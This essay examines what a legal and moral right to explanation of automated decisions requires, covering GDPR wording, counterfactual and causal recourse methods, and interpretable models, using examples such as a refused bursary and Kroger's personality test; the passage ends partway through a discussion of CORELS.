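# Explaining the Result or the Algorithm: What a Right to Explanation of Automated Decisions Requires

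## What it means to explain an automated decision

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes about a person from data, with little or no human judgement in the individual case. Banks decide on loans this way, employers sift job applications, and universities and exam boards have used such systems to allocate places and grades. Some systems apply rules that their designers wrote by hand. Others predict who will repay a loan or finish a degree, using a model that a computer has fitted to records of past cases. The person the decision is about, called the decision-subject, often sees only the result.

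Several laws give people subject to automated decisions what lawyers and computer scientists usually call a "right to explanation", but they disagree about what the explanation must cover. An outcome explanation is an account of why one person got a particular result, for example which facts counted and what would have changed it. A mechanism explanation is an account of how the system turns inputs into results for everyone, including its rules, weights, data and design. Outcome assessment is a different activity, in which an auditor checks a system's results for accuracy or bias across all the people it decides about. The auditor can find that a lender refuses too many women without being able to tell any one woman why it refused her.

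People want explanations for more than one reason. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (Edwards and Veale, 2018) describes a loan applicant rejected by a credit-scoring model. She cannot easily find out whether somebody entered her data wrongly or how to improve her chances next time, and it is even harder for her to prove that the system discriminates against her. An explanation of her own result might answer the questions about her data and her chances. Discrimination is harder to detect from that explanation because it shows up in how the system treats other people.

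### The wording in dispute

Most of the argument concerns a few phrases in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). Its duties fall on the controller, defined as the person or body that "determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016). For a university bursary, the controller is normally the university, even if an outside firm supplied the software.

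Articles 13, 14 and 15 all require a controller that takes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22 to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and "envisaged consequences" of the processing for them. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person. Article 14 applies when it gets the data from somewhere else, and generally gives it a month at most to provide the information. Article 15 applies when the person asks. When the data is collected, no decision has been made yet, so the controller can describe the system but cannot give reasons for a result. A request under Article 15 may well arrive after the decision. Some scholars infer from the identical wording that a general description is enough under all three articles, while others think the later timing of Article 15 requests calls for a fuller account.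 Courts have since had to choose between these readings.

The GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, already gave people a right to "knowledge of the logic involved in any automatic processing" of their data. According to Edwards and Veale, even lawyers took little notice of this right, and hardly anyone went to court over it.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and "contest the decision". The article does not mention an explanation. Recital 71, one of the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles and help readers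 interpret them, repeats these safeguards and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Unlike articles, recitals are usually considered non-binding, so Edwards and Veale conclude that the two texts together cannot firmly establish a right to explanation.

The phrase that most clearly describes an outcome explanation therefore appears in the part of the GDPR with the least legal force. The binding phrase, "the logic involved", sounds more like a mechanism explanation. But the information provided about that logic must be "meaningful", and the same law lets people contest individual decisions, which is hard to do without knowing the grounds.

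The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. When a controller makes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement, it must give them "information about decisions" of this kind taken about them, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Like the article they replace, the new articles do not use the word "explanation". Article 15, in the UK chapter on the *Rights of the data subject*, still includes "meaningful information about the logic involved".

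The EU's own text may also change. In October 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position for simplifying the data protection rules, which they announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council had yet to take this position into talks with the other EU institutions.

### A worked example: the refused bursary

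An invented university grants a bursary to every applicant who scores 60 or more. It calculates the score like this:

score = 5 × grade average + 0.2 × attendance percentage + 20 × school's past completion rate

Grades run from 0 to 10. The completion rate is the share of the school's former pupils who finished their degrees, from 0 to 1. One student applies with a grade average of 6.0, attendance of 80 per cent and a school completion rate of 0.4. She scores 54, and the university refuses her. The table compares her with the average applicant, who scores 64.

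| Input | Weight | Student | Her points | Average applicant | Average points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade average | 5 | 6.0 | 30 | 7.0 | 35 | −5 |
| Attendance (%) | 0.2 | 80 | 16 | 85 | 17 | −1 |
| School's completion rate | 20 | 0.4 | 8 | 0.6 | 12 | −4 |
| Score | | | 54 | | 64 | −10 |

The university could send her a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different result. She is 6 points short. Each grade point adds 5 points to her score, so she needed 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 more grade points, and the university could tell her that she would have received the bursary with a grade average of 7.2. The completion rate has a weight of 20, so a rise of 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3 would also have been enough. The university could just as truthfully tell her that she would have received the bursary if her school's rate had been 0.7. Attendance alone could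 not have changed the result, because perfect attendance would have added only 4 points and left her at 58.

Both letters are true. With the grade letter, she can work on her grades before she applies again, an ability the literature calls recourse. She learns from the school letter that the record of other pupils, whom she may never have met, counted against her and that she could not have changed it. A university that doesn't want to discuss the school term can send only the grade letter without saying anything false. If she received both letters, she could work out that 1.2 grade points weigh as much as 0.3 of completion rate, but not how much attendance counts or who chose the weights.

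A feature attribution is a list of the inputs with a number for how much each pushed the result up or down. Her attribution, measured against the average applicant, is in the last column of the table: grades −5, attendance −1, school −4. She can now see that her school lowered her score almost as much as her grades did. She still can't see the pass mark, so she might reasonably conclude that she should bring her grades up to the average. That would remove the whole −5, but she would score 59 and fail again. The numbers also depend on the comparison the university chose. If it had compared her only with applicants from her own school, the school's entry would have been 0, because they all have the same completion rate.

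To give a mechanism explanation, the university would publish the formula, the pass mark and the origin of the weights. Suppose its statisticians chose the weights that best predicted which earlier bursary holders finished a degree. Readers could then see that two applicants with the same grades and attendance may get different answers because they went to different schools. The difference between a school at 0.4 and one at 0.9 is worth 10 points, as much as two whole grade points. Readers could also question the data, which don't show how rejected applicants would have done with a bursary. A student who thinks it wrong to judge her by her school's record could base her argument on this explanation, but not on the grade letter.

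This document is identical for every applicant, so it contains nothing specific to her. To get her 54 from the formula, she needs her own three inputs, and few applicants know their school's completion rate. Once she has the inputs, she can work out both counterfactuals and any attribution by hand.

Suppose that her true grade average was 7.4 and that a clerk entered it as 6.0. Her correct score is 37 + 16 + 8 = 61, and she should have had the bursary. The explanations above all still describe the calculation accurately, because the system did use 6.0, but they differ in whether she would notice the mistake. The grade letter would alert her at once, since she knows that her average is above 7.2. The school letter would not alert her, and she would probably put the refusal down to bad luck. An attribution of −5 for grades might puzzle her if she knew that the average applicant has 7.0, because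 her true average would have given +2. She could check the result by putting 7.4 into the published formula, but only if she knew the completion rate. With any rate below 0.35 she would have been refused even with the correct grades, so without knowing the rate she could not tell an error from a low-scoring school.

She can find the mistake fastest by reading the line "grade average: 6.0". Article 15 entitles her to her personal data and to information about the logic, and Article 5, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires the controller to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data. None of this would help her if the 6.0 were correct and she objected to the weight given to schools.

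### Two older pairs of terms

Lawyers and regulators had drawn similar lines before, in slightly different places. Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), separated model-centric from subject-centric explanations. A model-centric explanation provides one set of information to everyone. It may cover the purpose and type of the model, the data behind it, its performance on new cases, how its developers tested it, and a simplified account of how inputs become outputs. A subject-centric explanation starts from one record, such as the student's, and they list four kinds:

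- what changes in the data would have changed the decision (they call this kind sensitivity-based, and it is the counterfactual idea)
- which records in the training data most resemble this person's
- what characterises the people who received similar treatment
- how confident the system is about this person, and how often it gets similar people wrong

The distinction between model-centric and subject-centric explanation is close to that between mechanism and outcome explanation. A useful test is whether the answer would change if another student asked the same question, as only a subject-centric answer would. The two distinctions don't match exactly. Edwards and Veale count performance figures as model-centric, but a breakdown of error rates by group is outcome assessment. A subject-centric explanation also doesn't require a decision or even a real person, since an applicant could enter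 made-up grades before applying and see what the system does with them.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), made a different distinction in guidance it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes process-based explanations, which concern the governance of a system across its design and use, from outcome-based explanations, which concern "what happened in the case of a particular decision". The guidance applies this distinction to six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact.

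The ICO's distinction between "process-based" and "outcome-based" explanations differs from the one between mechanism and outcome, as its rationale type shows. The process-based part of a rationale explanation covers the organisation's procedures, such as how it chose a model that people could interpret. The outcome-based part includes "how the model's components (its variables and rules) transform inputs into outputs", which is effectively a mechanism explanation. In the bursary case, the ICO's scheme splits the mechanism explanation, putting the formula on the outcome side and the account of how the statisticians chose the weights on the process side. The clerk's 6.0 belongs in the outcome-based part of the data explanation, which the ICO recommends partly because people can then challenge a decision that used incorrect data.

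The ICO had a practical reason for mixing the two. To explain the student's score of 54 in any detail, the university has to mention the weights, which are the same for everyone. A line such as "grades: 5 × 6.0 = 30 points" explains the outcome and also discloses part of the mechanism. French law requires something similar of public bodies. Edwards and Veale describe a 2017 decree under which an administration must disclose the parameters and, where appropriate, their weighting as applied to the person concerned. A controller can therefore satisfy both demands with one document if the model is as simple as this one.

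### Why a black-box model has no short mechanism explanation

The bursary formula is an interpretable model, which means it is simple enough for a person to follow the calculation. People cannot follow a black-box model's calculation, either because its owner keeps it secret or because it is too complex. Secrecy could make even the bursary formula a black box to applicants, but the university could fix this by publishing the one-line formula. Companies often resist such disclosure, and Recital 63 of the GDPR gives their trade secrets some protection, but it does not let them refuse people all information.

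Complexity is the harder obstacle, because publication does not remove it. In a system of hand-written rules, the logic is explicit. A learning algorithm, as Edwards and Veale explain, uses past inputs and results to produce a model whose logic is implicit and not designed for people to read. Even if the owner printed out every number in such a model, applicants would learn nothing from it.

The bursary formula is short because each input acts alone. One more grade point adds 5 to the score for every applicant, whatever her attendance or school. In a complex model the effect of one input depends on the others, so a better grade might help one applicant a lot, make no difference to another and count against a third. A full description therefore has to cover the combinations of inputs. With each input divided into ten bands, 3 inputs give 1,000 combinations and 20 inputs give 100 billion billion.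 Edwards and Veale mention that LinkedIn claimed to hold more than 100,000 variables on each user. Many of those, such as how long somebody takes to click, have no everyday meaning.

A developer can write a simplified summary of a model, such as a ranking of the inputs by their average importance. Edwards and Veale point out that such a summary is incomplete by definition, since a complete one could replace the model. It may also be least accurate for unusual applicants, who are perhaps the most likely to ask for an explanation. In 2017, however, Edwards and Veale knew of no empirical research on this.

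It can be feasible to explain a single result even when explaining the whole model is not. Edwards and Veale illustrate this with a diagram that plots applicants on two variables, with a winding boundary between the accepted and the rejected. One rejected applicant only has to move a little in one direction to cross the boundary. Another is in a small pocket of rejection and could get out by raising or lowering either variable. That applicant would surely also want to know why the pocket exists, which is a question about the model's mechanism. In both cases, anyone who can run the model can change an input and see whether the decision changes, without understanding how the model works inside. However, finding a change worth telling the applicant about takes a separate search.

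## The case for explaining the result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, described a way to carry out that search and argued that controllers should offer the results to anyone who asks. They started from the position of the decision-subject, who usually wants to do something about a decision and can often do so without knowing how the system works. On their account, an explanation should help her understand why she got the decision, contest it if it is wrong, and see what she would have to change to get a different one in future.

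A lender might refuse a loan to a woman with a recorded income of £30,000 and tell her that it would have accepted her with £45,000. She learns that her income was too low. If she really earns £48,000, she can contest the refusal. Otherwise, she can judge whether the pay rise she expects would justify applying again.

Like Edwards and Veale, Wachter and colleagues found no binding right to an explanation in the GDPR, so they recommended that controllers provide counterfactuals voluntarily. They wanted people to get counterfactuals after both favourable and unfavourable decisions, even if a human had taken part in the decision.

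They used an idea from the philosophy of knowledge to argue that such a statement is an explanation, even though it leaves out how the system reached its result. Suppose a woman trusts a colleague because he is a Capricorn, and would stop trusting him if he turned out to be a Leo. His star sign explains her trust, however silly the belief. In the same way, a recorded income of £30,000 explains the refusal if the lender would have approved the loan at a different figure. The claim is only about what the model's output depends on, so it can be true even if income has nothing to do with repaying loans, and the lender can make it without knowing what causes people to repay.

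### How the search works

When developers train a model, they keep the past cases fixed and adjust the model's weights until its outputs match the known results. Wachter and colleagues turned this round. They kept the weights fixed and adjusted one person's data until the output matched the result she wanted. The computer looks for the altered data x′ that make this quantity as small as possible:

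λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the person's real data, and x′ is the altered version.
- f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, and y′ is the target output. The squared gap between them is zero when x′ hits the target, and it grows quickly as x′ misses by more.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the real and the altered data. Without this term, the computer could return any successful applicant at all, however little she resembled the person asking.
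- λ (lambda) sets how much a miss matters compared with the distance.

When λ is small, the search stays close to the real data and falls short of the target. The method therefore raises λ step by step and repeats the search until the output is close enough. The student who was refused a bursary in the earlier example needs a grade average of 7.2. If only her grades may vary and each half grade point counts as one unit of distance, a λ of 0.1 gives an average of 6.8 and a score of 58, and a λ of 1 gives 7.16 and 59.8. Larger values bring the average closer to 7.2.

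The distance needs a common scale, because nobody can compare a grade point with an exam mark directly. For each feature, Wachter and colleagues divided the size of the change by the median absolute deviation (MAD), and then added up the results:

d(x, x′) = sum over all features of |change in the feature| ÷ MAD of the feature

The MAD of exam marks is the median of the distances between each person's mark in the data and the median mark. If the MAD is 4 marks for the exam and 0.3 points for the grade average, then raising the exam mark by 8 counts as 2 units of change, and so does raising the grade average by 0.6. A change of a given size counts for less in a feature that varies a lot between people, and a few extreme cases hardly affect the scale.

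Measuring distance by adding up the sizes of the changes, rather than their squares, also keeps the explanation short. With squares, changing two features by 1 unit each would give a distance of 2, while changing one feature by 2 units would give 4, so the computer would spread small changes over many features. Without squares, both distances are 2, and the computer tends to concentrate the change on whichever feature affects the output most. The decision-subject then gets a sentence about one or two facts instead of twenty.

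The computer can get stuck at an x′ that is better than nearby values but worse than one further away. Wachter and colleagues started each search from several random points and kept the best result. They also suggested giving people the other results.

### Law school grades and diabetes risk

They first tried the method on records of American law students. A small neural network with 941 weights predicted each student's first-year grades from race, previous grade average and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. A prediction of zero was average, and they asked what would have had to be different about each student for the network to predict zero.

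| Person | Grade average | LSAT | Race in the data | Prediction | Change that gives 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 39.0 | white | 0.17 | LSAT 34.0 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 48.0 | white | 0.54 | LSAT 32.4 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 28.0 | black | −0.77 | LSAT 33.5 and race white |
| 4 | 2.4 | 28.5 | black | −0.83 | LSAT 35.8 and race white |
| 5 | 2.7 | 18.3 | white | −0.57 | LSAT 34.9 |

The first two students already had above-average predictions, so their counterfactuals describe how much worse they could have done in the exam and still had an average prediction. Person 5 would have needed 16.6 more LSAT points to raise the prediction by 0.57. Person 3 needed a larger increase, 0.77, but only 5.5 more LSAT points once the race entry changed too, which suggests that race made a large difference to the prediction.

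A black student who received the statement for person 3 would have evidence that the model treated her differently because of her race. But a statement that didn't mention race would not show that the model ignored it, because a counterfactual covers only some of the facts that a result depends on. Wachter and colleagues themselves thought outcome assessment was better for finding systematic bias.

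The researchers had to adjust their method to get these readable results. When they used unscaled squared distance, a grade point counted the same as an LSAT point, so the nearest alternatives came from changing the grades. Person 5 would have needed a grade average of 8.4, and person 2 one of −1.6. The search also produced race values such as 0.3, although the data allowed only 0 and 1. To fix this, the researchers ran the search once with each permitted value and kept the nearer result.

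Their second test used a database about diabetes among women descended from the Pima, a Native American people. A similar network calculated a risk between 0 and 1 from eight inputs, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. The researchers asked what would bring each woman's risk to 0.5. The first woman would need an insulin level of 154.3 two hours into a test, and the second a level of 169.5. The third would need a glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. The altered data gave a risk of 0.51 in all three cases, which is within the method's tolerance. The paper doesn't give the women's original values, so readers can't tell how large these changes were. Although the statements resemble what a doctor might say, a patient can't directly set her insulin level.

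### Why applicants and controllers might both want this

A layperson can read a counterfactual in a few seconds. Wachter and colleagues doubted that anyone could explain the logic of a network with more than ten million parameters in a way that is meaningful to the public, because human working memory holds only about seven items. If they are right, a law that required such an explanation would in effect ban many standard models.

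They also thought counterfactuals were easier to use than the main alternative for explaining single results, a simple model that imitates the complex one near the person's data. How well the imitation works depends on how wide an area it covers. They illustrated this with a wavy curve and a person who wants a score of −10 or lower. The imitation fitted most closely around her current position predicts that an input of −2.5 would give her a score of −10, but the true score there is 91.5. Imitations fitted over wider areas don't get her the score she wants either, and one slopes the opposite way. A counterfactual search finds an input of 2.15, which does. They designed the curve to make this point, and they tested neither kind of explanation on real readers.

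Controllers can use counterfactuals with models of almost any complexity, because a counterfactual explains a result without simplifying the model. The original search method suits models such as neural networks, where a computer can calculate how a slight change in the input shifts the output. For other models, *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) lists alternatives, including genetic algorithms, which try many altered records and combine the best to make new ones. Images are harder to explain this way, because changes too small for people to notice can make a network label a picture as something else, and people would learn little from seeing those changes. Wachter and colleagues wanted more research before anyone relied on counterfactuals for images.

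The approach also takes little work, because software can write the explanations without human help. In the 2017 tests, any optimiser that could train the model seemed able to run the search. But a controller must generate the counterfactual when it makes the decision or keep a copy of the model, because the model may later change. The search is also easy only if an approximate answer is acceptable. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines five types of counterfactual by exact logical conditions and finds them generally intractable to compute, except in restricted settings such as data with only yes-or-no features. A lender that uses the best result from several quick searches avoids this problem, but it can't promise the applicant that no smaller change would have been enough.

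Counterfactuals also appeal to companies because a lender can send one without disclosing its model's weights, its code or the customer records used to train it. Courts have had to decide how far trade secrets may limit an explanation, and a controller that gives only counterfactuals has less reason to worry about how they rule. Applicants also learn less about how to game the model by improving their data without becoming more likely to repay. This protection is only partial, because an applicant whose letter mentions a low bank balance could borrow from a relative for a week.

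Both of these advantages shrink as explanations give applicants more information. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, pointed out that a varied set of counterfactuals, or a tool for testing changes themselves, would serve applicants better. But with enough answers from either, an outsider could reconstruct the model. Wachter and colleagues assumed a reasonable limit on how many counterfactuals a controller must provide. Whoever sets that limit decides how to balance the applicant's range of options against the secrecy of the company's model.

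### Why people are owed a way to change the result

These arguments show that counterfactuals are convenient, but not that a controller owes them to anyone. *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) gives a moral reason to provide them. People make plans in which each step depends on the one before. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better-paid job, and the job to look after a family. Being refused the loan upsets the whole plan, and she can't make a new one unless she knows what would get her approved.

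Small setbacks can lead to larger ones. In a study from New Jersey, where public transport is poor, 42 per cent of people with suspended driving licences said they had lost their jobs. Of those, 45 per cent could not find another.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano therefore value recourse as something a person has all the time, even when nobody has refused her anything. They compare it to friendship, in which you value a friend's favours now but also value knowing that she would help if things went wrong. Recourse similarly gives people confidence that they could get a bad decision reversed, and that confidence gives them a reason to plan at all. They add an argument for readers who don't judge actions by their consequences. In the tradition of Kant, human dignity rests on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life, and a person can't exercise that capacity under rules she has no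 way to understand or satisfy.

Under this argument, a controller must do more than make a true statement about its model. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano imagine a student who learns the grade average required for a computer science course and retakes classes for a year to reach it. By then demand has grown and the university, which never committed to keeping the requirement, has raised it, so she still falls short. They propose that such advice should stay valid, either permanently or until a stated date, or that the controller should apply whichever rule is more lenient, the old or the new. Wachter and colleagues had also suggested that controllers could bind themselves by contract.

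In *From Explanation to Recommendation*, Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022) used the capability approach to ask what makes advice of this sort good. The approach, developed by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, judges people's situations by what they are really able to do and be. A formal possibility is not enough, because people also need the money, qualifications or contacts to make use of it. In a case adapted from Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, a lender advises an undocumented immigrant to open a savings account, but she may have no real opportunity to do so. By this standard, the best advice is the change that suits her circumstances, even if another change is smaller on the controller's scale.

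However, their argument also separates aims that Wachter and colleagues had hoped to serve together. "If you were younger, you would have got the loan" may explain a refusal perfectly, but nobody can act on it. Advice to pay off some debt may be useful and still hide the fact that age counted for more. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien conclude that recourse consists of recommendations, not explanations, and they warn that treating it as explanation can mask bias. In the law school results, for example, a university that passed on only the changes a student can make would have removed race from the statements for persons 3 and 4, although that was the most important information for them.

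### When a changed feature is not an action

Advice may fail even when it names a feature the borrower can change. To reach an income of £45,000, the refused borrower can look for another job, ask for a raise or work longer hours, and Barocas and colleagues showed that the choice matters. They considered a lender whose model uses income and length of employment. If the applicant moves to a better-paid job, her income rises but her length of employment drops to zero, and the lender may refuse her again. If she stays and waits for a raise, both features improve, and she may qualify before her income reaches £45,000. She wouldn't learn this from a letter that mentions only income.

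The letter is still true, because a counterfactual describes what the model would have done if everything else had stayed the same. But people can seldom change one thing and keep everything else the same. Wachter and colleagues saw this difficulty and noted that a counterfactual can alter several features at once. They treated features as independent because they wanted people to be able to check their data for mistakes. A clerk who mistypes someone's income doesn't change how long that person has been employed. The objection is therefore a serious problem for using counterfactuals as advice, but a minor one for using them to spot errors.

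The "nearest" change has a similar problem. The MAD measures how much a feature varies between people, which may have little to do with how hard the feature is for one person to change. According to Barocas and colleagues, an extra year in the job might equal $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the two lenders could give the same applicant different advice.

Using judgement to estimate how much effort each change takes has its own risks. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a student with a grade average of 3.0 and 1200 points in the SAT, a university entrance test. She can qualify by raising her grades to 3.6 or her SAT score to 1500. If 0.1 grade points take as much effort as 10 SAT points, raising her grades takes as much effort as gaining 60 SAT points, while the SAT route requires 300, so she should work on her grades. (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano miscalculate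 the 60 as 600 and conclude that she should retake the SAT.) But a student who does well in one-off tests and struggles with coursework might still prefer the SAT.

A lender would have to know about the applicant's health, family and plans to tailor the advice. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on her privacy to respect her choices. The lender would also gain the power to steer her, perhaps towards a loan at a more profitable interest rate.

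### Modelling what an action would do

Karimi and colleagues accepted that counterfactual explanations make poor advice and tried to improve them. They looked for the action that would take the least effort, rather than the smallest change in the data, and included its effects on the other features. They did this with a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each feature depends on others in the real world.

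In their example, a bank grants a loan if salary + 5 × bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. An ordinary counterfactual would tell him to earn $100,000 or to have $30,000 in the bank. Now suppose that people like him save 30 per cent of their salary, so that his balance equals 0.3 × salary plus an amount particular to him. The calculation then has three steps:

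1. Work out the personal amount from his present data: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = $2,500.
2. Change the salary, say to $85,000.
3. Recalculate what depends on it. His balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000.

He now has 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000 and gets the loan. Each extra dollar of salary counts as $2.50 once the savings are included, so he needs a raise of $10,000 rather than the $25,000 in the ordinary counterfactual. By the paper's measure, the raise also takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 directly to the balance.

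In other cases the ordinary advice fails outright. A farming team told that its rice would yield more at a higher altitude might move its fields uphill, where the lower temperature would cancel the gain. Karimi and colleagues proved that, in general, acting on a counterfactual is guaranteed to produce the feature values it describes only if the changed features don't affect any others.

They also tried the method on German credit records. One applicant, a man of 32, had asked for $1,938 over 24 months. His nearest counterfactual was to be 38, which meant waiting six years. Under the causal method, he would wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42 per cent less effort. Among 50 refused applicants, the older approach required on average 39 per cent more effort than theirs when the bank's model was a logistic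 regression, which is based on a weighted sum, and 65 per cent more when it was a decision tree. These figures show how much effort the method could save if the causal equations are right, but they don't test the equations. The researchers had estimated them by fitting straight lines to the same kind of records, and nobody followed a real applicant to see whether the advice worked.

To give such advice, a lender has to know which features affect which others, and by how much. The method also assumes that no hidden factor influences several features at once. The lender must also know how an action combines with existing habits, such as whether someone who borrows from her family to top up her account will keep saving from her salary. Karimi and colleagues concede that the true causal model is "rarely known". The survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022)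 reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. It also describes a later method that achieves recourse with high probability using only knowledge of which features affect which, without the exact equations.

Wachter and colleagues recommended counterfactuals partly because a controller could produce them without this kind of knowledge. A lender that trains a model to predict repayment doesn't learn from it what happens to people's savings when they change jobs. Publishing the whole model wouldn't tell the applicant either, but it would at least show her that her length of employment counts. She probably knows better than the lender how a new job would affect it.

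## The case for explaining how the system works

A letter about a refused loan reaches the applicant after she has made her plans. If she had known the lender's rules from the start, she could have used what she knows about her own job and savings to plan around them. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases a moral right to explanation on this need to know the rules in order to plan. One of her examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify weak teachers for possible dismissal. The model was complex and its details were proprietary. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why, and those who stayed can hardly have known what would protect them the following year.

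Vredenburgh's name for what these teachers lacked is informed self-advocacy. It consists of three abilities:

- representation, which means telling the people who make the rules what one's interests are
- agency, which means planning ahead so as to meet the rules
- accountability, which means challenging decision-makers over mistakes and unfairness

She thinks people have a strong claim to these abilities wherever an institution has power over them that they can't reasonably avoid. That includes courts and welfare offices. It also includes some private bodies, because people may need a loan or a job to carry out any plan at all.

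An outcome explanation can help with accountability and with reapplying, but it does little for representation because it seldom states the rule. Vredenburgh gives the example of the US Federal Communications Commission, which asked for public comments in 2017 on repealing its net neutrality rules. Without an explanation, most people could not have understood a question about whether internet providers should treat all data equally. US agencies therefore publish the reasons for a proposed rule with the rule.

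She wants decision-makers to give two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation states the relevant rules and the main reasons for them. A causal explanation states the rules and what generally brings about the result they are meant to reward, such as repaying a loan. A lender might explain that it looks at debts in relation to income, why it considers this relevant, and what helps borrowers keep up their payments. An applicant who acted on this information would become a safer borrower, whereas one who acted on a counterfactual might only appear safer.

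Vredenburgh admits that producing causal explanations "requires doing social science". The lender therefore faces much the same difficulty as with causal advice on recourse, although here it needs only a generalisation about borrowers. Few lenders would do even that research just to write a letter.

### Kyle Behm and the personality test

In 2012 Kyle Behm, an engineering student in the US state of Georgia, applied online for hourly jobs at seven companies, including the supermarket chain Kroger. He had held similar jobs before, but all seven turned him down. Weber and Dwoskin's *Are workplace personality tests fair?* (Wall Street Journal, 2014) reports that Kroger's application form contained about 80 personality questions. Applicants had to say how far they agreed with statements such as "You have no big worries". Algorithms scored such tests, sometimes as red, yellow or green, and applicants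 who scored red rarely got an interview. A Kroger employee told Behm, who had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about 18 months earlier, that he had scored red, which indicated that he might ignore customers if he felt upset or angry.

His father, a retired lawyer, contacted all seven companies. Most denied any fault but suggested they could find Kyle a job if he agreed not to take legal action. Father and son instead complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that handles discrimination at work. Kroger later dropped many of the questions that had troubled them, and a newer version of its test had only 12 personality statements.

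Behm never received an explanation, but his father could file a complaint on the strength of a single word from an employee. Vredenburgh doesn't think this counts against a right to explanation, because most rejected applicants don't have a lawyer for a father and would not have recognised "red" as a possible sign of discrimination. Even people who know which fact counted against them may not see what is wrong with using it. Some employers, for example, check credit scores on the doubtful assumption that they indicate trustworthiness. An applicant who is told only that she was rejected because of her credit score can't dispute that assumption, because she doesn't know the employer made it.

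A counterfactual explanation would have helped Behm even less. Suppose Kroger had told him that he would have got an interview if he had agreed that he had no big worries. He already knew he could have given more agreeable answers, but he thought doing so would be unethical. His complaint was about the test, so he needed to know what the questions were meant to measure and whether the answers predicted job performance. Even the EEOC had trouble finding this out, because Kronos, which administered Kroger's test, opposed the agency's attempts in court to obtain its internal studies of whether its assessments worked.

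### How much detail the rules need

Some philosophers doubt or deny that people have a right to explanation, including Taylor (2024) in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* and Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) in *No right to an explanation*. Vredenburgh accepts that the right exists only if decision-makers can provide the explanations without too great a burden. To limit that burden, she asks only for "functional transparency", or knowledge of the general rules that connect inputs to outputs. Decision-makers would not have to explain the code or trace how the program ran in each case. If the model is too complex to state as rules, a developer can build a simpler model with explicit rules and check on new cases whether the two agree.

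Her best example is an algorithm the Australian government used to detect welfare overpayments. It spread people's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned $26,000 in six months and claimed benefits in the other six, when she earned nothing. The algorithm would treat her as earning $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights (Vredenburgh writes 24), which was too much for the benefits she received. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show that their debt notices were wrong without any further information about their own cases.

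This worked because the rule was one line of arithmetic and people knew when they had earned their money. Vredenburgh recognizes that simplified rules for a complex model may be too inaccurate to help and could make people think they understand a decision when they don't. When a high-stakes process hands out harms or entitlements, she would bar decision-makers from using rules that people have no opportunity to understand, which would rule out some of the systems that are hardest to explain. When such a process hands out benefits, she would accept a rougher explanation if it leaves all the competitors equally well informed.

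### Models that people can read

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, say more precisely what makes a model too hard to understand. They call it inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can work out in their head what it would do with a given set of inputs. Four properties make this easier:

- In a linear model, equal steps in an input always change the output by equal amounts.
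- In a monotonic model, more of an input always pushes the output in the same direction.
- In a continuous model, a small change in an input never makes the output jump.
- A model of low dimensionality has few inputs.

The bursary score in the earlier example has all four. The decision changes abruptly when the score reaches 60, but anyone who has read the formula knows that threshold.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should use interpretable models from the start. Like Edwards and Veale, she points out that no simplified account of a black-box model can match it completely. An interpretable model needs no such account because its calculation is itself the explanation.

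Her main example is COMPAS, a secret scoring system that American courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors. Using records from Broward County in Florida, an algorithm called CORELS produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years for only three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- people with more than three previous offences

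The model predicts no arrest for anyone else. On the Broward County data, its rates of correct and false predictions were similar to those of COMPAS.

CORELS looks for the list of rules that makes this sum as small as possible:

share of past cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

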